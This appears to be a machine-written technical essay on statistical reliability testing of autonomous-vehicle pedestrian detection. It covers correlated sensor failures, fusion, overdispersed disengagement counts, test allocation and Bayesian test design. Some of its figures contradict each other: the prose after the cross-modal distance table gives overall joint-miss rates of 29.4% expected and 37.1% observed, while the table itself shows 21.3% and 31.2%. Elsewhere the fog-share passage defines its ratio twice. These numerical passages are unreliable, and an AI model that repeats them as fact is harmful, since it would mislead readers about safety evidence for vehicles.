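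*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the variance the model requires is difficult to estimate, so the model is mainly conceptual. The model also describes versions chosen at random from a large population rather than one particular pair. Two identical cameras mounted side by side and running the same network would receive almost the same image and make many of the same errors, so the probability that both miss could be close to the full 2.71%.

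### LiDAR, radar and thermal cameras

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed with deliberately different methods, which find different inputs difficult. They showed that such diversity reduces joint failures, and that versions can in theory do better than independence. If a and b are the miss probabilities of two different sensors in each condition, both miss with an average probability of

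E[ab] = E[a] E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive if the sensors tend to do badly in the same conditions, and negative if one does well where the other does badly.

LiDAR supplies its own light, radar uses radio waves, and a thermal camera detects heat. Pairing each with the camera from the previous example shows how much the choice of second sensor could matter. The figures are again invented, and each sensor misses about 2.7% of pedestrians on average.

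| Second sensor | Clear day | Foggy day | Clear night | Foggy night | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar camera | 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 20% | 0.28% |
| LiDAR, impaired by fog | 1.8% | 20% | 1.8% | 20% | 0.17% |
| Radar, unaffected by light or fog | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| Thermal camera, better at night | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.02% |

The candidates for the second sensor are equally good on their own, but the best pairing has less than a tenth as many joint misses as the worst. Foggy nights account for almost three quarters of the pedestrians that both the camera and the LiDAR miss, so testing the pair only on clear nights would overstate its reliability.

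*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for fully automated cars. Cameras, LiDAR and radar each preserve only part of the information the car needs, so engineers should judge redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

The best recent evidence on joint errors comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded whether both, one or neither detected each of 187,544 labelled objects. The third and fourth columns of the table compare the results expected if errors were independent with the observed results.

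| Distance | Missed by camera / by LiDAR | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% / 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% / 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% / 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% / 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% / 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

If the two detectors' errors were independent, both would be expected to miss 29.4% of pedestrians across all distances, but both missed 37.1%. Distance doesn't explain the gap, since joint misses were more common than expected in every distance band. Within 10 m, where detection is most urgent, there were almost twice as many as expected. Small or partly hidden objects are probably difficult for both sensors. For example, both detectors missed 82% of pedestrians who were far away and returned few laser pulses.

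The sensors partly complement each other. Of the traffic cones, 16.8% were found only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks, whose large surfaces return many laser pulses. Cao and colleagues found similar differences between pedestrians and cars on two other datasets. The share of objects that both detectors missed fell when stronger detectors were used, so the percentages describe this pair of detectors, not cameras and LiDAR in general.

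The miss rates are high partly because Cao and colleagues count a detection only if the detector's box and the true box, seen from above, overlap by at least 30% of the total area they cover. For a pedestrian whose box is 0.7 m square, a sideways error of 40 cm counts as a miss, although the car might still brake. They also count each object separately in every labelled frame, so the figures do not give the share of encounters in which both sensors fail.

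The analysis includes neither light nor weather, which is its main gap for estimating reliability at dusk or in fog. Cao and colleagues left them out because the datasets describe them only for whole scenes, and such a description can't explain why the camera found one pedestrian in a rainy frame and missed the next. They also leave radar and thermal cameras to future work. The data show that errors are dependent at a given distance, but not how much more dependent they become after dark.

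### What fusion does with a bad sensor

All these calculations assume that the car reacts if either sensor detects the pedestrian. A designer may instead require both to agree, to reduce false alarms. With the two similar sensors from the example, the system would then miss a pedestrian whenever at least one sensor does, which happens in 2 × 2.71% − 0.28%, or 5.1%, of demands, almost double the 2.71% for one sensor alone.

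Modern systems often follow neither rule and instead feed both sensors' data into one network, which learns how much weight to give each. If the network keeps giving a degraded sensor too much weight, its output can be wrong. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) shows a simulated drive with camera images altered to imitate low light. An existing driving system with a camera and LiDAR mistook the gravel beside the road for the road itself and left the carriageway on a bend. The paper's own method, which reduces the influence of unreliable data, completed the route. This is a single illustrated drive, but it shows that having LiDAR doesn't guarantee that a car can do without its camera.

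*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) likewise reports that combining a corrupted sensor with a sound one could give worse results than using the sound one alone, in a task where a network assigns every measured point to a class and an object. Sensor failures and shifts in calibration lowered the scores of leading methods by 5 to 16 percentage points. A method that estimates how much to trust each sensor lost 1.2 points when sensors failed, compared with about 5 for one of the leading methods.

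Some faults affect both sensors at once, whatever the weather. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), independence is a reasonable assumption when direct sunlight blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring distances. The assumption can fail when software delays or freezes the data before fusion, or when the calibration between sensors is wrong. A sensor that has turned by one degree on its mount places a pedestrian 50 m away almost 90 cm to one side of their true position. The system may then fail to match the two sensors' detections of that person, although each sensor appears to work normally. Errors also become dependent when one processing stage passes them to the next, a process Pan and colleagues modelled.

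### Field counts that vary too much

Encounters can also depend on one another. Littlewood and colleagues consider independence reasonable for a reactor's protection system, because months may pass between demands on it. But a car may meet 20 pedestrians in an hour, all in the same fog, with the same dirty windscreen and the same software, so its misses are likely to come in clusters.

Counts of events in equal periods can reveal such clusters. If events are independent and occur at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, like the photon counts in a pixel, so its variance equals its mean. To compare actual counts with this rule, statisticians calculate the dispersion

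φ = (1 / ν) Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ)² / μᵢ,

where yᵢ is the observed count in month i, μᵢ is the count that the model predicts, and ν is the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. A value near 1 agrees with the Poisson model, and a higher value means that the counts vary too much, which statisticians call overdispersion.

Pan and colleagues applied this to the Californian disengagement records mentioned earlier, which contain 479 events from four companies over 24 months. Their model accounts for each company's monthly mileage and a steady trend in events per mile.

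| Company | Disengagements | Dispersion φ | Monthly change in events per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.8% |

The counts for Waymo varied about twice as much as a Poisson model predicts, and those for Pony AI three times as much. If Waymo's record covers all 24 months, chance alone would give φ a standard deviation of about 0.3 around 1, and would rarely produce a value as high as 2.03. The values for Cruise and Zoox are compatible with a Poisson model.

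Pan and colleagues account for the extra variation by multiplying the standard errors by √φ. For Waymo, this raises the standard error of the monthly trend from 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points. The apparent improvement of 2.1% a month, which was weakly supported before the correction, is then indistinguishable from no change, so they advise continued monitoring instead of reporting progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear with the larger standard errors.

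The same correction would make the winter forecast less precise. With a dispersion of 2.03, the standard deviation of the 80 expected misses grows from 8.5 to about 12. A count of 100 would then be only 1.7 standard deviations above the forecast instead of 2.4, so the team would have much less reason to conclude that the dependence on light it had measured had not held.

The correction widens the margins but doesn't explain the variation. Pan and colleagues mention clustered months, changes in the fleet and different mixes of routes as possible causes. Weather might be another, but their model doesn't include it. A dispersion near 1 doesn't prove independence, because monthly totals can hide clusters within a day and differences between vehicles. The records cover whole vehicles, so the values in the table can't be used directly as the dispersion of missed pedestrians.

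### Recording errors jointly

To measure how dependent the errors are, a team would have to record all sensors over the same encounters and keep one row per encounter. Each row would contain the illuminance at the pedestrian, the visibility, the distance, whether each sensor detected the pedestrian in time, and the longest run of frames in which each sensor missed the pedestrian. It would also identify the vehicle, drive and software version, so that the team could check whether errors cluster by any of these.

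Suppose such a record contains 500 encounters on foggy nights, and the camera and the LiDAR each miss the pedestrian in 100. If their errors are independent, they should miss the same pedestrian in about 20 encounters, with a standard deviation of 3.6. If this happens in 45 encounters, the errors are not independent in this condition. The team can then use the measured joint rate of 9% instead of the 4% it would get by multiplying the two sensors' miss rates. The team doesn't need to know why the sensors fail together, but it needs separate results for each condition.

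The record must also include the pedestrians whom neither sensor detected. Estimating their number from the overlap between the sensors would assume independence, which is what the team is testing. In this example, each sensor detects 400 pedestrians and both detect 345, so at least one sensor detects 455. If the detections were independent, there would be 400 × 400 / 345, or about 464 pedestrians in total. This would imply that both sensors missed only about nine pedestrians, when they actually missed 45. The team therefore needs an independent source for who was there, such as staged encounters or a roadside camera with its own lighting.

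## How much testing rare conditions require

A separate miss rate for each condition is useful only if there are enough encounters in that condition to measure it. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a component fails in fewer than 0.1% of twilight encounters takes about 3,000 independent twilight encounters without a failure. If 5% of encounters happen in twilight, a team needs about 60,000 encounters from ordinary driving to get that many. At 20 pedestrian encounters an hour, that takes about 3,000 hours.

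Even a component with a true failure probability of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing this test by getting through 3,000 demands without a failure. The team can instead allow up to 12 failures in about 19,400 twilight demands, which still gives an upper bound of 0.1%. The same component would then pass about 80% of the time, but collecting that many twilight demands would take about 390,000 demands from ordinary driving.

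The amount of testing required grows faster when conditions are combined. Suppose fog is present in 5% of demands and rain in 10%, independently of each other and of the light.

| Condition | Share of demands | Demands needed in ordinary driving | Hours at 20 demands an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twilight | 5% | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Twilight with fog | 0.25% | 1.2 million | 60,000 |
| Twilight with fog and rain | 0.025% | 12 million | 600,000 |

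Staging encounters avoids the wait for rare conditions to occur. Three light levels, each with and without fog and with and without rain, make 12 combinations, which require 36,000 encounters at 3,000 each. However, if each of the 12 upper bounds on the failure rate has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is 46%. Keeping that chance to 5% requires about 5,500 failure-free encounters per combination, or 66,000 in total.

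A limit of 0.1% in every combination may be stricter than necessary. Showing that the component fails on fewer than 2% of demands in foggy twilight takes only 150 demands. If foggy twilight accounts for 0.25% of all demands, those failures add at most 0.005 percentage points to the overall failure probability. But a pedestrian who crosses the road in foggy twilight may still face a 2% risk of being missed, even if the overall failure probability is low.

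### Dividing tests among conditions

A team can test in proportion to use, so that 5% of its tests take place in twilight. The plain failure rate then estimates the overall probability without any weighting. It can also choose the number of tests nᵢ for each condition and weight the results by the shares wᵢ. If pᵢ is the failure probability in condition i, the variance of the weighted estimate is

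V = Σ wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ.

For a fixed total number of tests, V is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). Conditions that are common or have a high failure probability therefore get more tests. Suppose 70% of demands come by day, 5% in twilight, 20% at night and 5% in fog, with failure probabilities of 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.6%. The overall failure probability is 0.155%, and the best allocation puts about 59% of tests in day, 7% in twilight, 24% in night and 10% in fog.

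| Allocation of 10,000 tests | Tests in fog | Standard error of the overall estimate | Upper bound for fog at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 500 | 0.039 points | 1.5% |
| Smallest variance | 1,025 | 0.038 points | 1.2% |
| Equal numbers | 2,500 | 0.049 points | 0.9% |

The last column assumes that fog produces the expected number of failures. The allocation with the smallest variance hardly improves the overall estimate and leaves fog with an upper bound twice its true failure probability. An error of one percentage point in the figure for fog shifts the overall estimate by only 0.05 points, so testing fog thoroughly adds little to the precision of the overall estimate, which is all the formula optimizes. A team that also wants to show that the failure probability in fog is below 1% needs about 1,800 fog tests.

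The formula also needs the failure probabilities that the tests are meant to estimate. Suppose the team runs 100 pilot encounters in fog. If the failure probability is 0.6%, there is a 55% chance that none of them fails. If the team then enters zero for fog, the formula assigns no further tests to fog. Entering the upper bound of 3% instead raises fog's share of the tests to 20%.

### Berk's Bayesian test design

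In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) calculated how long a car must drive to show that a sensor makes fewer than one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. Their Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution for the unknown error rate, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. The prior is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, which become a + x and b + t after x errors in t hours.

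With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a standard choice when nothing is known beforehand, the system must drive 19.2 million hours without an error, or about 2,200 years continuously, to reach a 95% probability that it meets the target. A classical test, which corresponds to a = 1, would take 30 million hours, so the supposedly neutral prior reduces the required driving by about a third. Berk and colleagues conclude that road tests on this scale are infeasible for most purposes.

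Berk and colleagues account for weather by averaging the error rates, weighted by how often each kind of weather occurs, and dividing the test hours in the same proportions. In their example, 65% of the hours are sunny, 15% rainy, 15% cloudy and 5% snowy, so 960,000 hours are in snow. They can then count all errors together, but the test does not separately establish reliability in snow. With the same prior, 960,000 error-free hours would show only that the error rate in snow is below 2 in a million hours, which is 20 times the target. In a region with more snow, the overall rate could exceed the target even if the original test succeeded. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that weather shares vary by region and leave measuring each condition's error rate to other work.

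Berk and colleagues also considered three identical sensors that decide by majority vote. If the sensors' errors are independent, each sensor needs only 40 hours of error-free testing for the system to meet the target. With a correlation of 1 in 10,000 between their errors, each needs 5,900 hours. Showing that the correlation is that low would take roughly 31 million hours without two sensors failing together, assuming each sensor makes about one error in 3,100 hours, the rate that 5,900 hours of testing can demonstrate. That is more driving than the direct test of one sensor, so the shorter test is useful only if other evidence establishes the low correlation. They expect that demonstrating it will need additional driving but do not say how much.

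### Labelling fewer images

A fleet can collect images cheaply, but people have to label them before anyone can count the errors. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examines ways to estimate accuracy in use from fewer labels. One method sorts images by the network's confidence. The most confident 80% of images receive 20% of the labels, the next 10% receive 40%, and the least confident 10% receive 40%. The estimate then weights each group by its share of all the images.

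On three digit classifiers that suited the data, this method needed 20% to 38% as many labels as random sampling for the same precision, but on three classifiers trained with some digits' labels swapped, it needed about three to four times as many as random sampling. The method takes the fewest labels from the group of high-confidence predictions, where an overconfident network makes many errors. This is a serious weakness for testing in fog, since a component trained in clear weather may be just as overconfident there.

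Li and colleagues' preferred method chooses images that produce activity in the network's last hidden layer resembling that of the whole collection, without using the confidence scores. In most experiments it needed about half as many labels as random sampling, and for two steering networks tested on images with altered lighting it needed 38% and 48% as many. For a classifier with 98.7% accuracy it needed about 70% as many, so the reduction may be small for the very reliable components that need the most tests.

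In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) choose images that the network is likely to get wrong. They then correct for this choice, so that an error on an image ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. On a digit classifier with 95 errors in 10,000 images, labelling 200 random images found about two errors on average, while the version of their method guided by the network's confidence found 45. Small random samples can also be misleading. In one set, 18 of the 30 samples contained no errors, giving an estimated accuracy of 100%.

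In the published comparisons, the version that found the most errors gave less precise estimates than random sampling for all five networks tested. In the worst case, it would have needed about seven times as many labels to be equally precise. A version that combines confidence with distance from the training images was more precise than random sampling for three networks and less precise for two, and it found roughly two to nine times as many errors. A team therefore has to decide whether it mainly wants examples for retraining or a precise estimate.

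These experiments used older networks and mostly fewer than 1,000 labels. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) cites later research on adaptive test selection and on automatic substitutes for the human labeller. This kind of sampling reduces the number of labels needed but not the amount of driving, because the collected data must already contain the foggy encounters.

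### What prior evidence can replace

Before road testing starts, engineers may have good reason to expect few failures because of other evidence, such as the verification of a simple backup system. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) developed a form of conservative Bayesian inference that uses such evidence. An assessor needs to supply only a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most ε", rather than a complete prior. The method then finds the prior that gives the least favourable conclusion among all those that fit the statement.

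For a test without failures, this prior places the confidence θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit p that the team wants to demonstrate. For small probabilities, 95% confidence then takes

n = ln(19(1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

failure-free demands. For the twilight limit of 0.1%, with ε = 0.01%, this comes to about 830 demands if the prior confidence is 90%, 3,300 if it is 50%, and 5,700 if it is 10%. The method needs fewer tests than the 3/n rule only if the prior confidence is above about 56%.

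Zhao and colleagues calculated the mileage needed to show that automated cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Their method requires 69 million if the assessor is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer, and 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends the method, likewise finds a substantial advantage only if the design gives strong reason to expect safety before road testing.

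A single failure can cancel this advantage. In the twilight example, if the assessor with 90% prior confidence also believes that the failure probability is at least 1 in a million, one failure raises the requirement from 830 demands to about 7,700. The classical requirement rises less, from 3,000 to about 4,700. The Bayesian requirement rises more because the statement about ε allows for a component that almost never fails, and a failure is strong evidence against that possibility.

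*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* applies conservative inference to narrowly defined conditions of use, such as urban driving by day on dry roads within a certain speed range. It also distinguishes misses from false alarms. If the prior evidence leaves open the possibility that one of these two failure types never occurs, no amount of further failure-free testing can restore 95% confidence after a single failure. When failures are logged without their type, this problem can go unnoticed and lead to a claim that is too optimistic.

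According to the same paper, if the assessor doubts that outcomes are independent, confidence rises at first as failure-free demands accumulate but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may mean only that easy conditions have persisted. A team can reduce this doubt by spreading its twilight tests over many evenings and places.

Prior evidence has to concern the condition in question, so good results by day don't justify 90% confidence about fog unless the team can show that they carry over. With only the prior statement, testing can't support a claim better than ε, because the least favourable prior puts no probability below ε when there are no failures. Zhao and colleagues left tests that deliberately oversample difficult conditions to future work.

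### Uncertain shares

The weights wᵢ can be as uncertain as the failure probabilities. Weather records give the share of foggy hours, but the estimate needs the share of pedestrian encounters that take place in fog. If f is the share of foggy hours and r is the number of encounters per foggy hour divided by the number per clear hour, the share of encounters in fog is

w = fr / (fr + 1 − f).

Fog may keep people at home, or it may form when they walk to work. Let r be the number of encounters per hour in fog divided by the number per hour without fog. If 5% of hours are foggy and r lies between 0.5 and 2, fog accounts for between 2.6% and 9.5% of encounters. The camera's own count would be too low in fog, so the team needs counts from a second sensor or taken at the roadside.

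A team can carry such ranges through to the overall estimate. To find the highest possible value, it sets every share to its minimum, then raises the worst condition's share toward its maximum, then the next worst, and so on until the shares add up to 100%. To find the lowest value, it raises the shares in the opposite order, starting with the best condition.

| Condition | Failure probability | Possible share | Shares for the lowest estimate | Shares for the highest estimate |
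|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1% | 60–80% | 80% | 60% |
| Twilight | 0.3% | 3–8% | 3% | 8% |
| Night | 0.2% | 12–30% | 14.5% | 22.5% |
| Fog | 0.6% | 2.5–9.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| Overall | – | – | 0.133% | 0.186% |

The overall estimate changes by less than half, because the failure probabilities are fairly similar. If fog is untested and the team uses a failure probability of 1 for it, the range becomes 2.6% to 9.6%. A team that knows less about how the component performs in fog needs a more accurate estimate of how often fog occurs.

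The failure probabilities also need upper bounds, and each bound or range adds to the chance that at least one is wrong. A team that wants 95% confidence overall can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them. Zhao and colleagues' method of small cells instead combines variances as if all estimates were independent, but the shares can't be independent because they add up to 100%.

### Excluding a condition instead of testing it

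A manufacturer may exclude fog from the operational design domain. In the four-condition example, this lowers the overall failure probability from 0.155% to 0.13% if the car never operates in fog. If the car's monitor fails to recognise fog in 10% of foggy encounters, the missed encounters make up about 0.5% of those that remain. Without fog tests, the manufacturer has to assume that the component fails in all of them, which raises the overall figure to about 0.65%. Allowing fog after 500 fog tests that put an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure probability in fog would give an overall figure of about 0.20%.

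It takes about 300 foggy encounters without a miss to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of them, and the same number without a failure to show that the component itself fails on fewer than 1%. Either result limits fog's contribution to about 0.05 percentage points. Excluding fog therefore saves testing only if the monitor is easier to test than the component or more likely to pass. It often will be, because testers can check a visibility sensor without a pedestrian, and a component that fails on 0.6% of demands has only a 16% chance of completing 300 without a failure.

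Twilight is easier to exclude than fog because the car can calculate when twilight begins. But excluding it would interrupt the service every morning and evening, and 3,000 staged encounters may cost less than those interruptions.

### Deciding how much is enough

Someone must set the acceptable failure probability before anyone can calculate how much evidence is needed. Berk and colleagues suggest taking it from norms or requiring automated driving to have fewer accidents than human drivers. Dong and colleagues proposed a similar human benchmark for the underwater vehicle. A system could meet an overall benchmark and still perform poorly in fog, so a regulator would also need a limit for each condition. Matching the fog limit to human drivers would require measuring how often they fail to react in time to a pedestrian in fog.

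The team also has to fix its plan before testing begins. Suppose it plans to stop after 3,000 demands if there are no failures, but to extend the test to 4,700 if there has been one failure and to 6,300 if there have been two. Each result would give a valid 95% bound if the team had chosen that length in advance. With the option to extend, a component whose failure probability is exactly at the 0.1% limit passes 9.4% of the time instead of 5%. Berk and colleagues warn against adjusting a test's length to the errors observed. A team that wants the option to continue can use a stricter bound at each stage, so that the total chance of wrongly passing the component stays at 5%.
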